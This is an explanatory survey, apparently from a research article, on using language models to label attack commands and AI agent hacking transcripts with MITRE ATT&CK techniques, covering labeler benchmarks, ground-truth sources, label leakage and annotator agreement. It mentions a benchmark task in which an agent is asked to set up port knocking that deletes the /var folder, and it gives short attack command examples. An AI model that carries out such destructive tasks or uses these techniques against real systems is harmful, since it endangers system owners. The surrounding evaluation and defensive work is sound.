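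The name list was meant to fix an error that all the models made, which was to give the correct technique name with the wrong identifier, or the reverse. For step 6, a model might write "Ingress Tool Transfer (T1048)", although that technique's identifier is T1105. A lookup can detect the conflict but not whether the name or the number is wrong. Giving models the list beforehand raised HR@5 for techniques by an average of 6.4 points. This gain is a rough indication of how many errors were mismatches of this kind, although the list may also have helped models include techniques they would otherwise have missed.

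Lupinacci and colleagues then ran the pipeline with Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic cloud model, as an upper reference point. HR@5 was 90.91% for techniques and 74.76% for exact sub-techniques. The reduced graph therefore contains enough evidence to identify most of these techniques, and much of the local models' error comes from the models themselves. Retrieval did not measurably improve Sonnet's results, presumably because the model had already learned the definitions. Sonnet's scores may somewhat overstate its performance on unfamiliar attacks, because Atomic Red Team is public and its tests may be in the model's training data.

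The team also tested whether the graph was necessary by giving raw logs to gpt-oss-120b with retrieval. The input limit was 32,000 tokens (word fragments), and 56.73% of the raw logs exceeded it and produced no answer. For the logs that fit, HR@5 for techniques was 37.88%. Across all tests, including those with no answer, the model listed the correct technique in 16.4% of cases, compared with 66.57% for the execution graph.

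The full provenance graph exceeded the input limit in about half the cases. When it fit, HR@5 was 69.27%, slightly above the execution graph's overall score, but the two figures cover different sets of tests. The team set the limit to match the local model with the smallest capacity. Claude Sonnet 5 accepts up to a million tokens, and there is less reason to drop the file and network records when using a model with that capacity.

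### From five guesses to one label

A program that counts an agent's techniques has to decide which of a model's guesses to accept. If it kept all five guesses from gpt-oss-120b for each of the 347 tests, it would assign 1,735 labels, of which about 231 would be correct, a precision of 13%.

The obvious alternative is to keep only the first guess. The published scores don't give its accuracy directly, but they put limits on it. Let h be HR@5 as a fraction, m the mean reciprocal rank and a the share of tests in which the first guess is correct. Each of the other hits, h − a in total, adds between 1/5 (fifth place) and 1/2 (second place) to the reciprocal rank. It follows that

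2m − h ≤ a ≤ (5m − h) / 4.

At the technique level, gpt-oss-120b with retrieval has an HR@5 of 0.666 and a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.510. Together, these values imply that its first guess was correct in 35% to 47% of the tests, much less often than HR@5 alone would lead a reader to expect. For Claude Sonnet 5, the hit rate of 90.91% is only an upper limit on how often its first guess was correct.

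The name list and retrieval brought more correct techniques into the models' lists of guesses but did not rank them higher within those lists. Across the seven models, mean reciprocal rank divided by HR@5 averaged between 0.73 and 0.76 under each of the three prompts.

### Labeling commands in order

Gwak and colleagues use records that look more like an agent transcript. Their system, LADE, reads chronological sequences of snippets, each of which is a command line or a block of script. They took 35 attack sequences from AVIATOR, a public dataset of simulated intrusions. These sequences average about 990 snippets, with a median ratio of 42 harmless snippets to each malicious one. The researchers also built shorter sequences from the attack plans in Caldera, MITRE's tool for simulating attackers.

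LADE first determines whether a sequence contains an attack, then picks out the malicious snippets, and finally maps each snippet to techniques. If a sequence is too long for the model, the detection stage divides it into segments and carries a summary of the earlier ones forward. The mapping stage does not use these summaries. On the divided sequences, F1 for detecting an attack was 0.80 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.57 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. There were only six to twelve such sequences per model, too few to rank the models, but Gwak and colleagues suspect that the summaries lose detail.

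To map a snippet to ATT&CK techniques, the model describes the snippet, reads ATT&CK's definitions, scores each plausible technique from 1 (weak evidence) to 5 (compelling evidence), and ranks the techniques by score. With definitions of the 203 parent techniques, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the correct technique in its top three for 88.7% of snippets. gpt-oss-120b reached at most 84.0%.

By the same kind of calculation as before, gpt-oss-120b's first guess in LADE is correct 62% to 68% of the time, well above its 35% to 47% in Trace2ATT&CK. The tests differ in too many ways to credit LADE's method for the difference. In LADE, the model receives the text of one malicious snippet, while in Trace2ATT&CK it assigns a single label to a whole session that a program has pieced together from kernel events.

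The mapping scores also cover only snippets already known to be malicious. On AVIATOR, 75.2% of the snippets that Gemini marked as malicious were malicious, and it found 93.5% of the malicious ones. Many false alarms were ordinary commands, such as listing the active processes, that ran next to an attack step. Gemini's first technique guess was right for about 71% to 76% of malicious snippets. If the two kinds of error are independent and each marked snippet gets one label, only about 55% of the full pipeline's labels would be correct. This estimate is rough because the mapping test also included the Caldera snippets.

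Describing a snippet before labeling it slightly improved results for most models, but the description can omit the detail that determines the correct label. For example, Gwak and colleagues discuss a command that adds a program to the Windows registry's Run key. If the description leaves out the key's path, the model may choose Modify Registry (T1112) instead of Registry Run Keys (T1547.001). The same confusion occurs with threat reports, but here the original command contains enough information to choose between the two techniques. A cautious labeler would therefore give the model the original command along with the description.

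The ATT&CK definitions helped weaker models most. With them, Llama 3.3 70B had the correct technique in its top ten for 79.5% of snippets, up from 60.7%, while Gemini improved only from 95.0% to 96.1%. This is consistent with Claude Sonnet 5 gaining nothing from retrieval. An evaluator using a frontier model would probably gain more by working on the units and the checks.

### What carries over to agent transcripts

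Transcripts make the first stage easier because they already separate one tool call from the next. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026), which examines whether agents earn their answers in hacking challenges, treats each tool call and its output as one step. When a planning agent hands work to other agents, the method inserts their steps at the point of the handover and drops operations that only pass work along.

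An evaluator also doesn't need a provenance graph to find the commands the agent typed. In the eight-step run, the transcript covers both machines in one sequence, while a kernel monitor on the first machine would miss everything on the second. Scripts are the exception. If the agent ran the script it downloaded in step 6, a labeler would need the script's contents or telemetry from the second machine.

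Trace2ATT&CK's prompt would also need to change. Trace2ATT&CK prompts the model for five techniques that fit the whole sequence, so on the eight-step run it could find at most five of the ten correct labels. Prompting the model about each action, with the surrounding actions as context, would remove that limit. The definitions, name list and identifier checks could stay unchanged.

LADE's labels for harmless commands are less suitable. Its default category, "Benign/Isolated", separates an administrator's work from an intruder's, but every action in a transcript is the attacker's, so the labeler instead has to decide whether an action matches any technique at all. Neither system gives its model the output of the commands. That output could help with step 2, where the scan finds a second host as well as its open ports, but it would add a lot of text.

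Privacy is less of an obstacle for evaluators than for defenders. A transcript from an isolated practice network usually contains no real passwords or customer data, so an evaluator can send it to a frontier model. Transcripts from real intrusions raise the same confidentiality problems as telemetry.

As of October 2026, no published test appears to measure how accurately a language model assigns ATT&CK techniques to AI agents' transcripts. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* uses the closest method, labeling each step with a phase and a technique. But it uses ATT&CK only for binary exploitation and reverse engineering challenges, where it also draws on two other catalogs. Those challenges involve taking programs apart rather than moving through a network.

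## What can serve as ground truth for agent commands?

Measuring a labeler's accuracy on agent transcripts requires agent commands with known correct labels. No large public collection of these appears to exist. The nearest substitutes are scripted attack tests, agent tasks built around particular techniques, and detection rules that security teams have tagged with ATT&CK identifiers. The scripted tests have the most reliable labels, but they differ so much from an agent's improvised commands that evaluators still need a small set of real transcripts labeled by experts.

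### Scripted tests

Atomic Red Team, the library used for the Trace2ATT&CK results, consists of simple, focused tests that security teams run to check their defenses. Contributors file each test under one technique or sub-technique. Red Canary, the security company behind the library, describes a test as metadata plus a definition of how to execute it. The test file also lists any prerequisites. The commands for prerequisites are stored in separate fields from the attack commands, according to code documentation on pkg.go.dev.

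One test for T1222.002, which covers changing file permissions on Linux and Mac, runs `chmod` with a permission code and a file that the user supplies. With 700 and /tmp/file, the command is `chmod 700 /tmp/file`, which gives the file's owner full access and everyone else none. Someone chose the technique first and then wrote a script to carry it out, so nobody has to interpret a log afterwards to label the command.

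Lupinacci and colleagues turned the library into a benchmark by running 347 of its Linux tests on an Ubuntu machine and recording 29.8 gigabytes of kernel events. Although they installed prerequisites before each test, 181 tests ended in an error because a program was missing or the user account lacked permission. Those tests kept their labels, so the ground truth is the technique each script was written to perform.

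### Leaked and memorized labels

Label leakage occurs when the input contains the correct answer. Atomic Red Team is prone to it because the software that runs the tests uses ATT&CK identifiers in commands and folder names. Cryton is an attack-automation tool that can run the tests, and its documentation page, *Atomic Red Team*, includes sample output from the `chmod` test. The identifier T1222.002 appears in the test's name and in an error message about a missing folder, so a labeler could copy it without understanding the command.

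Lupinacci and colleagues replaced every technique identifier in the command lines with a placeholder, TXXXX.XXX, and hid file paths that might reveal the technique. A benchmark built from agent transcripts would also have to mask the output, as the error message shows, and any task instructions that name a technique.

Masking doesn't prevent contamination. A model that saw the test during training might still remember which technique's folder a command came from. Lupinacci and colleagues respond that their labels follow ATT&CK v19, which MITRE released on April 28, 2026, and Atomic Red Team adopted on May 2, after the training cutoff of every model in their study. So none of the models could have memorized a label that was new in v19.

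This argument applies only to labels that changed, and some changes don't affect the score. According to a footnote in *Symbolic Attack Chain Generation from Atomic Red Team Techniques* (2026), v19 moved three of the sixteen techniques in the paper's collection (T1112, T1070.004 and T1055) to a different tactic. They kept their identifiers, so a model that remembered the old test would still name the right technique. Lupinacci and colleagues accept that they can't rule out contamination for unchanged tests and suggest newly written attacks as a remedy. An easier check would be to rewrite existing tests with different file names and equivalent tools. If a model did much worse on the rewritten versions, it had probably relied on memory.

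### Other labeled commands

*RedShell* (2026) describes a collection of about 2,260 malicious snippets of PowerShell, the Windows command language. Each snippet is labeled with a tactic but not a technique, so the collection can't be used to test technique labels. Some of the snippets also come from Atomic Red Team, so the two sources aren't independent.

Benchmarks for AI agents can come with labels when each task is built around a chosen technique. *Your Harness is Not Secure* (2025) combines techniques that work on Ubuntu with malicious goals, and uses programs to check whether an agent succeeded. In one task, the agent has to set up port knocking (T1205.001) so that the right sequence of connection attempts deletes the system folder /var. Port knocking makes a machine respond to a secret sequence of such attempts. The checking program sends the sequence and then checks whether /var still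 exists.

These are real agents improvising their own commands, so the material is much closer to what a labeler will face. But the label describes the task the agent was assigned. It doesn't identify which of the agent's actions set up the port knocking, and it omits everything else the agent did. As described, the final check would also pass an agent that had deleted /var.

### Sigma tags

Organizations collect their logs in security information and event management (SIEM) systems and search them with detection rules. Each system has its own query language. Sigma is an open format for writing a rule once and converting it to these languages. Here is the core of an invented Sigma rule for step 3 of the eight-step run:

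```
logsource:
  product: linux
  category: process_creation
detection:
  selection:
    Image|endswith: '/cat'
    CommandLine|contains: '/etc/shadow'
  condition: selection
tags:
  - attack.credential-access
  - attack.t1003.008
```

The rule matches whenever a Linux machine starts the program `cat` with /etc/shadow in the command line. The tags give the tactic and technique the rule's author meant it to detect. Thousands of public rules have such tags, so an evaluator could run them over a set of transcripts and get labels with almost no effort.

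These are weak labels, which take little effort to produce and are right often enough to be useful, but are too unreliable to serve as ground truth. The invented rule misses an agent that opens the same file with `less` or a line of Python. As Lupinacci and colleagues point out, rules encode an analyst's hypothesis about an attack and can't identify variants that nobody has modeled. The rule also matches an administrator who reads the file for a legitimate reason, though this is a smaller problem in a transcript, where the agent issued every command.

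Sigma rules are also hard to apply to transcripts because they are written for telemetry. If an agent types `cat /etc/shad*`, the shell replaces the pattern with the full file name before it starts `cat`, so a rule that looks for `/etc/shadow` matches the telemetry. The same rule misses the command in the transcript, which contains only what the agent typed. Conversely, a crude text search of the transcript would match a command that the agent only wrote in its notes.

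Tags can also be too broad or incomplete. *Rule-ATT&CK Mapper (RAM)* (Wudali, Kravchik and colleagues, 2025) discusses a rule for SoapHound, a program that maps a Windows network's accounts and permissions. The rule has seven tags, including Account Discovery (T1087) and two of its sub-techniques, and any matching command would receive all seven, whatever it did. Another rule detects large numbers of locked accounts. Its only tag is Valid Accounts (T1078), although Brute Force (T1110), which covers password guessing, also applies.

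### Two studies of labeling rules

Wudali and colleagues built RAM to fill in missing tags automatically. It extracts program names, file names and other specifics from a rule and looks them up on the web. A language model then uses the results to rewrite the rule in plain English, proposes techniques, and compares each with the rewritten rule. RAM keeps techniques with a confidence score of at least 0.8.

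The test used 360 rules from a public collection by Splunk, which makes a widely used SIEM system. The scores below are averages per rule, and all the RAM versions used GPT-4-Turbo.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo with a plain prompt | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| BERT classifier | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| CodeBERT classifier | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| TTPXHunter | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| RAM, rule left as written | 0.46 | 0.39 |
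| RAM, rule rewritten without web results | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| RAM, complete | 0.75 | 0.52 |

The web results account for most of RAM's gain in recall. This makes sense for an obscure program like SoapHound, whose purpose a model may not know. But the pipeline as described would not stop the web search from finding Splunk's own page about a rule, which includes the rule's tags. Wudali and colleagues guarded against memorization by using only rules created or modified since November 2024, after GPT-4-Turbo's training cutoff. This filter is incomplete because a modified rule can be much older than its latest edit.

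The precision of 0.52 is also hard to interpret because a correct answer can count as an error, as it would if RAM proposed Brute Force for the rule about locked accounts.

Daniel, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *Labeling NIDS Rules with MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, studied rules for Snort, a program that searches network traffic for signs of attack. They collected 973 community rules whose web pages cited a total of 75 ATT&CK techniques. Only 33 techniques had the five examples they required for training a classifier. That left 900 rules, 720 for training and 180 for testing.

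Daniel and colleagues compared GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro with older machine learning methods. The best of the older methods was a support vector machine. It represents each rule by its words, giving more weight to words that are rare in the collection, and finds the boundary that best separates rules with a given technique from rules without it. Unusually, the language models chose the classifiers and wrote the code to train them.

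The best support vector machine had an F1 of 0.87 on the 180 test rules. The best language models reached 0.62 when given a list of all the techniques and two worked examples. Without the list, no language model exceeded 0.36. On the 73 rules for the 42 rare techniques, which had too little data to train the classifiers, the language models scored between 0.20 and 0.23.

All three language models are more than two years old, so the size of the gap is out of date. The classifier may also have done better because it learned the habits of the people who tagged the rules. If they usually gave the same technique to similarly worded rules, a classifier trained on 720 of their rules would learn that pattern, and a language model with two examples couldn't. The F1 of 0.87 would then measure how well the classifier imitates the taggers, which is useful for tagging new Snort rules but much less useful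 for labeling an agent's commands.

### How well these sources fit an agent's run

An Atomic Red Team label applies to a whole test rather than to each command. Suppose a test for T1560.001 uses five commands to create a folder, write a dummy document into it, download an archiving program, pack the folder and list the result. A correct labeler would give T1105 to the download, T1560.001 to the packing command and no label to the other three. If an evaluator copies the test's label to every command, that labeler will agree with the ground truth on only one command in five.

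An evaluator can remove some setup steps automatically, because the test files list prerequisites separately. Agents mix setup steps with the attack itself. An agent may find halfway through an attack that it has no network scanner, install one, fix a broken configuration file and retry the scan. Someone has to read the sequence to decide which of these actions should have a label.

Agent commands also differ from scripted tests. An Atomic Red Team test is short, and its author knew which technique it should demonstrate. An agent may write a Python script that scans a network, tries a list of passwords and logs in wherever one works, all in a single tool call. That action needs several labels, and a scripted test with one label can't measure whether a labeler would find them all.

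The mix of techniques in a set of tests or rules also depends on what contributors chose to write, so it may differ greatly from the mix agents use. Suppose a labeler is right on 95% of network scans and 55% of searches for private keys. Its accuracy is 75% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, but 91% on runs with nine scans for every key search. An evaluator could reweight the benchmark to match real runs, but would first have to label some real runs to learn the frequencies.

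### Can a model enlarge an expert set?

Because expert labels are expensive, one option is to have a language model label more examples and train a classifier on all of them. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) tested this on CVEs, the public records of known software flaws, by predicting which techniques a flaw would let an attacker use. Analysts at the Center for Threat-Informed Defense had hand-labeled the 1,207 CVEs in its gold set, or reference set.

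They first rejected a shortcut that uses published tables to map a flaw's general type to related attack patterns, and those patterns to techniques. The shortcut gave 53% of the labeled CVEs from 2024 the same sub-technique, T1574.007, which covers hijacking the list of folders where a system looks for programs. That share is implausibly high for real attacks, and it arose because the tables gave every flaw of a broad type the same long list of techniques.

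They then used Qwen3.5 122B, an open model, to label new CVEs. On the 121 expert-labeled CVEs reserved for testing, its labels had a micro F1 of 0.39 against the experts'. An earlier check on just 30 CVEs had given a misleadingly high 0.47. The table compares classifiers trained with and without the model's labels. Recall at 5 is the share of a CVE's correct techniques that appear in the classifier's top five predictions, and each figure is an average of five training runs.

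| Training data | Recall at 5 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 243 expert-labeled CVEs | 0.556 | 0.114 |
| 972 expert-labeled CVEs | 0.673 | 0.177 |
| 972 expert-labeled and 297 model-labeled CVEs | 0.655 | 0.169 |
| 972 expert-labeled and 984 model-labeled CVEs | 0.651 | 0.151 |

More expert labels improved both recall and macro F1. The model's labels did not reliably improve recall, and the larger batch of them lowered macro F1. That drop suggests worse results on rare techniques, which were the main reason for wanting more data.

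Bonhomme and Dulaunoy reached this result after two unreliable comparisons. The model's labels appeared to do harm in one pair of training runs and to help in a comparison over five runs. Each run produced 40 versions of the classifier, and both comparisons were unreliable because the researchers kept the version that did best on the test set. With so few test cases, luck had a large effect on which version that was. Three identical runs gave recall at 5 of 0.636, 0.683 and 0.685. The figures in the table come from a corrected procedure that selects the version on separate data.

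The study doesn't rule out model-made labels in general. Qwen agreed with the experts slightly less than the classifier already did (0.39 against 0.41), so training the classifier on Qwen's labels was unlikely to improve it much. A stronger model or human-reviewed labels might do better, and the result may not apply to commands, because the study used short descriptions of flaws. Before training on a model's labels, an evaluator should measure their agreement with experts on well over 30 cases.

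### A small gold set from agent transcripts

A gold set for agents should start with a random sample of actions from many complete runs, covering several agents and target networks. The sample has to include actions that match no technique, because many of a labeler's false positives come from these actions.

The required size depends on the precision or recall the evaluator expects and the acceptable margin of error. For an expected precision p and a 95% margin of error d, the number of labels to check is about

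n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d².

With p = 0.75 and d = 0.05, n is 288. This assumes that errors are independent, but a labeler that misreads one command in a run will probably misread similar commands in the same run. If each run supplies m labels and the correlation between errors within a run is ρ, the required sample is n multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten labels per run and a correlation of 0.1, the evaluator needs about 550 labels from 55 runs. Labeling a short sample from each of 55 runs is therefore much better than labeling a few long runs from start to finish.

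A technique that accounts for 1% of these labels will appear only five or six times. To find more examples, the evaluator can search the remaining transcripts with Sigma rules and a language model, then have experts label the results. Scores on these cases should stay separate from the main results, because a search finds the cases easiest to recognize. Atomic Red Team tests can cover techniques that never appear in the sample, and their scores should also stay separate.

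Two experts should label each command independently, with the whole run in view but without a model's suggestions, which might influence them. They should be able to assign several techniques or none. A third expert can settle differences, but the original labels are worth keeping because experts often disagree. Separate fields should record whether the command worked, whether it was only setup, and whether the label depends on the agent's stated reasoning. Evaluators can then apply different counting rules without relabeling the commands.

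Two more practices in Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's dataset are worth copying. The dataset records the source of every label and keeps automatic labels in a separate column, so users can tell a rule match or a model's prediction from an expert's judgment. It also converts all identifiers to a single ATT&CK version.

The evaluator should use some runs to develop the labeler's prompts and reserve the others for one final test. Each run must go entirely into one set, or the same repeated scan could end up in both. The final test runs should also be newer than the labeler's training cutoff and stay unpublished while the test is in use.

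## Why do experts give the same action different labels?

Two experts can label the same action differently without either making a mistake. One command can serve several goals, and its meaning can depend on what the agent did before and afterwards. Some technique definitions overlap, and annotators differ in how much detail they think the evidence supports. Researchers have measured how often annotators agree on threat reports, and agreement ranged from mediocre to fairly good. Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for agent transcripts.

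### One command with several goals

In step 5 of the eight-step run, the agent logs in to a second host with a private key it has found. Remote Services: SSH (T1021.004) describes how it moved, and Valid Accounts (T1078) describes how it gained access, which was through an existing account rather than a software flaw. Both labels are correct, but if annotators may give only one, someone who studies stolen credentials will probably choose differently from someone tracing the agent's path through the network.

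Cheng and colleagues found the same problem in threat reports when they built the test sets for CTI2TTP. When a sentence described two attack actions, such as stealing a password and then moving to another machine, annotators often disagreed about which technique was the main one. They disagreed even though the rules for the new reports allowed several techniques per sentence.

Allowing several labels helps, but annotators still have to decide when to add a second one. If every SSH login with a stolen key also counts as Valid Accounts, the extra label adds little information about any single login, but it would raise the technique count for this run from ten to eleven.

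### Missing context

Lupinacci and colleagues give the command `rm -rf /tmp/logs/*` as an example of deleting a log folder. The deletion may be housekeeping if the agent's own scanner has filled the folder and the disk is nearly full. If the folder holds a record of the agent's logins, and the agent empties it just after stealing documents, File Deletion (T1070.004) is the obvious label. An annotator who sees only the command has to guess. Even the housekeeping case is debatable, because ATT&CK's entry for File Deletion also covers files that intruders themselves leave behind.

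Defenders have a related problem, since many attack techniques look like ordinary administration. *Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, 2025), a project of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, calls a technique ambiguous if its observable characteristics are not enough to determine intent. One example is System Network Configuration Discovery (T1016), because administrators also look up network settings.

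They describe three levels of context that can help. Peripheral-level context comes from outside the network, such as intelligence about threats to a particular industry. Chain-level context consists of the techniques that occur before, after or alongside the one being labeled. Technique-level context covers the details of the event: who acted and with what privileges, what they ran and when, and which files or machines it affected. For the deleted logs, the theft just beforehand is chain-level context, and the account and the folder's location are technique-level context.

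The project aims to separate malicious from benign activity, which isn't the difficulty with an agent's transcript. Chain-level context can also help an evaluator choose a technique, but some connections between steps are stronger evidence than others. In LADE, Gwak and colleagues distinguish a functional link, where one command uses something another produced, from a contextual link, where a command merely fits the surrounding attack. The upload in step 8 has a functional link to step 7 because it uses the archive step 7 created. A log deletion that happens to follow a theft has only a contextual link to it, so annotators can reasonably disagree about its label.

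Sometimes the transcript doesn't contain enough evidence to determine which label applies. It may show that the agent emptied a folder but not what the folder contained. In *Context to Confidence*, Cunningham and Feffer (2026) tried to find the smallest set of logs that defenders need for ambiguous techniques. They rated each log source on six measures, including how precise its data is and how much it reveals about intent. An evaluator could use a similar procedure to decide when annotators need telemetry as well as the transcript.

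### Overlapping definitions and different levels of detail

*Modeling Semantic Ambiguity* (Meng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The adversary acquired administrative credentials from the server." One expert might choose OS Credential Dumping (T1003), assuming the attacker extracted the credentials from memory. Another might choose Unsecured Credentials (T1552), assuming they were stored unprotected. An agent's command would usually show which assumption is right.

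Other overlaps remain even when the command is visible. Suppose an agent runs a script that makes a program start whenever the machine boots. The action fits Boot or Logon Autostart Execution (T1547), but also Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059), because the agent used a script to make the change.

Ingress Tool Transfer (T1105) covers bringing files into a network, while Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol (T1048) covers taking data out. Annotators can still confuse them because attackers use similar tools for both. For example, the command `rsync "$SRC" "$DST"` copies files without showing whether the source or the destination is outside the network. To tell which, the annotator has to find the earlier lines that set the two variables and know which machines belong to the victim.

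Annotators can also agree on the technique but disagree on how specific the label should be. If the upload in step 8 used HTTPS, one might choose T1048.002, which covers asymmetrically encrypted protocols, while another might stay with T1048. *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (Das, Banik and colleagues, 2026) uses a sub-technique when the report contains enough evidence and the parent technique otherwise. Its 150 reports have 524 sub-technique labels and 749 parent labels. The rule is sensible, but annotators still have to judge what counts as enough evidence.

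Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by recording only parent techniques. Their annotators still disagreed about sentences that clearly described a tactic, such as exfiltration, but not how the attackers carried it out. Some chose the most likely technique, and others left the sentence unlabeled. Meng and colleagues also consider the parent technique the harder choice, so dropping sub-techniques probably removes only a small part of the disagreement.

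### How often annotators agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items that get the same label from both annotators. This can be misleading, because some labels will match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two annotators label 100 actions with five techniques, and each annotator uses each technique 20 times. The chance that both choose a particular technique for an action is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so across the five techniques pₑ is 0.20. If they agree on 70 actions,

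κ = (0.70 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.625.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually call values from about 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial", but this is only a convention.

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when one answer is very common, as "no technique" probably is in an agent's transcript. Suppose two annotators each find a technique in 10 of 100 actions, but only five actions are on both lists. They agree on those five and on the 85 where neither found a technique, so they agree 90% of the time. They would agree 82% of the time by chance, so kappa is 0.44.

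The table lists studies of agreement on ATT&CK labels in threat reports. *CTI-HAL* uses Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance.

| Study | Annotators | What they compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | 2 | Ratings of 147 existing ATT&CK labels in 25 reports | Weighted kappa 0.67 |
| *CTI-HAL* | 2 | Techniques for matching passages in 12 reports on the hacking group APT29 | Mean alpha 0.70 |
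| *AnnoCTR* | 2 | Sets of techniques found in 9 reports (416 sentences) | Mean F1 54% |
| Cheng and colleagues, new reports | 3, two per report | Presence or absence of each technique in each sentence of 150 reports | Kappa 0.76; macro F1 81% |
| Cheng and colleagues, TRAM reports | 3 | Cases from 21 reports that went to a joint review | Kappa 0.74; macro F1 78% |

These figures describe quite different tasks. In Das and colleagues' study, the reviewers rated labels already in the dataset as supported, partially supported or unsupported. That is easier than choosing techniques from the whole catalog, and seeing the label may have influenced them. Their ratings matched for 132 of the 147 labels, or 90%. But each reviewer rated 119 labels as supported, so chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement.

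The CTI-HAL figure leaves out disagreement about which passages should be labeled. In one report, the first annotator marked 22 passages and the second marked 19. Depending on how the researchers matched the text, the annotators had 9 to 12 passages in common and gave the same technique to 6 to 9 of them. Alpha for this report averaged 0.65. If the unmatched passages also count as disagreements, F1 between the annotators is 0.29 to 0.44.

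AnnoCTR's F1 of 54% probably understates the agreement experts can achieve. The second annotator had five years of professional experience but no time for extended training, and AnnoCTR states that the comparison was not a proper agreement study. Cheng and colleagues gave their annotators a 20-page guide, a qualification test and practice reports. That training may explain much of their higher agreement, but the tasks differ, so the scores are not directly comparable.

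Commercial security products also differ in the labels they assign. Meng and colleagues cite a study by Virkud and colleagues of three vendors' endpoint detection products, which watch individual computers for attacks. There was no agreement on technique labels for 51% of the malicious items the products had in common. Some of this may reflect differences in what the products detected rather than in how their makers interpret ATT&CK.

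### Comparing sets of labels

Ordinary kappa treats any two different answers as complete disagreement, which is too strict when an action can have several labels. If one annotator labels step 5 only T1021.004 and another labels it both T1021.004 and T1078, they partly agree, and their agreement should score higher than if the first had chosen only T1105.

Krippendorff's alpha can take partial agreement into account:

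α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the average distance between the annotators' answers for the same action, and Dₑ is the average distance expected by chance. The evaluator chooses how to measure distance. A common choice for sets is the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of shared labels divided by the number of different labels in the two sets combined. For step 5, the annotators share one of two labels, so the distance is 0.5.

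In an invented comparison covering four steps of the run, the second annotator labels step 7 as Data Staged (T1074) instead of Archive via Utility.

| Step | First annotator | Second annotator | Exact-match distance | Jaccard distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | T1552.004 | T1552.004 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | T1021.004 | T1021.004, T1078 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | T1105 | T1105 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | T1560.001 | T1074 | 1 | 1 |

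The average distance is 0.5 with exact matching and 0.375 with the Jaccard distance. To find the distance expected by chance, the evaluator pairs all eight answers with one another, regardless of step, and averages the distances. This gives 0.93 and 0.91, respectively. The same labels therefore give an alpha of 0.46 with exact matching and 0.59 with the Jaccard distance. An alpha value for sets of labels is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also states the distance measure.

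The same approach can give partial credit when two labels are different sub-techniques of the same parent technique. Das and colleagues' weighted kappa similarly counts a disagreement between "supported" and "unsupported" four times as heavily as one between neighboring ratings.

### Errors in the reference labels

Some labels are wrong under any reasonable reading of ATT&CK. Cheng and colleagues found two kinds of error in the TRAM dataset. Some labeled sentences described ordinary system activity or background rather than an attacker using the technique. Other sentences clearly described a technique but had no label, usually because they paraphrased it or named a tool instead of using familiar keywords.

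When experts leave out a label that applies, a labeler that assigns it has lower measured precision. When they include an unjustified label, a labeler that correctly omits it has lower measured recall, while repeating the label counts as correct.

Three analysts made the corrected dataset, TRAM-Clean, by reviewing 21 of TRAM's 150 reports without seeing any labeling tool's output. They marked each label as keep, remove or discuss, and proposed missing labels. A majority vote settled contested cases, and the analyst casting the deciding vote had to cite the relevant passage in ATT&CK's description of the technique. The analysts then checked that similar wording had the same label across reports. The corrected reports cover 37 techniques.

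The audit by Cheng and colleagues identifies the kinds of error in TRAM but doesn't give an error rate, because they chose the reports for variety rather than at random and don't report how many labels they added or removed. The kappa of 0.74 from the joint review measures agreement between the analysts, not the rate of errors in TRAM. The reviewed cases must have included many on which the analysts agreed, since a set of only disagreements could not score that high.

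Das and colleagues report that 34 of the 147 ATT&CK labels (23%) in their dataset changed after the two reviewers discussed their ratings. Nine were deleted and 25 were revised.

### A ceiling on measured accuracy

Annotation errors and disagreements limit the score of even a perfect labeler. Suppose each action has one correct label, and two equally accurate annotators make independent mistakes that never coincide. If they agree on 70% of actions, each is right about 84% of the time, because 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.70. A perfect labeler scored against one annotator would therefore get about 84%. Correcting the annotator's mistakes would raise that score.

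Correction doesn't help when two labels are equally defensible. Suppose 30% of actions have two such labels, and the gold set contains one of them, chosen arbitrarily. A labeler that always gives a defensible answer will match the gold label on the other 70% of actions and on about half of the ambiguous ones, for an accuracy of about 85%. It can do better only by learning which labels these annotators prefer, and that knowledge may be useless on another team's data.

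Meng and colleagues trained TTPXHunter on the short procedure examples in ATT&CK. Its accuracy was 95.2% on new examples of the same kind and 44.7% on expert-labeled sentences from threat reports. Meng and colleagues attribute poor transfer of this kind to inconsistent labels, but the expert-labeled sentences were also three times as long on average, so labeling habits alone can't explain the drop.

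The available scores don't show whether CTI2TTP labels reports better than experts do. Its F1 on the new reports is 0.87, compared with 0.81 between the human annotators, but its score compares lists of techniques for whole reports, while the human score compares individual sentences. A labeler can miss a technique in one sentence, find it in another and still get full credit for the report. The human score was also calculated before the annotators resolved their disagreements.

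### Resolving and recording disagreement

The best remedy for plain mistakes is adjudication, in which a third expert or a joint discussion settles each disagreement. Requiring a citation to ATT&CK's description, as Cheng and colleagues did, also lets others check the reasoning. But adjudication gives even an ambiguous action a single label. Unless the dataset keeps the original labels, readers can't tell a two-to-one decision from a unanimous one.

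Language models can help find labels that need review. Das and colleagues had four local models rate the 147 labels, and the best, Qwen3.6 27B, reached a weighted kappa of 0.80 with the adjudicated ratings. The two people reached 0.67 with each other, but that figure compares their ratings before discussion. Qwen's macro F1 of 0.72 was lower than its micro F1 of 0.94, which implies that it did worse on the rarer ratings that identify bad labels, "partially supported" and "unsupported".

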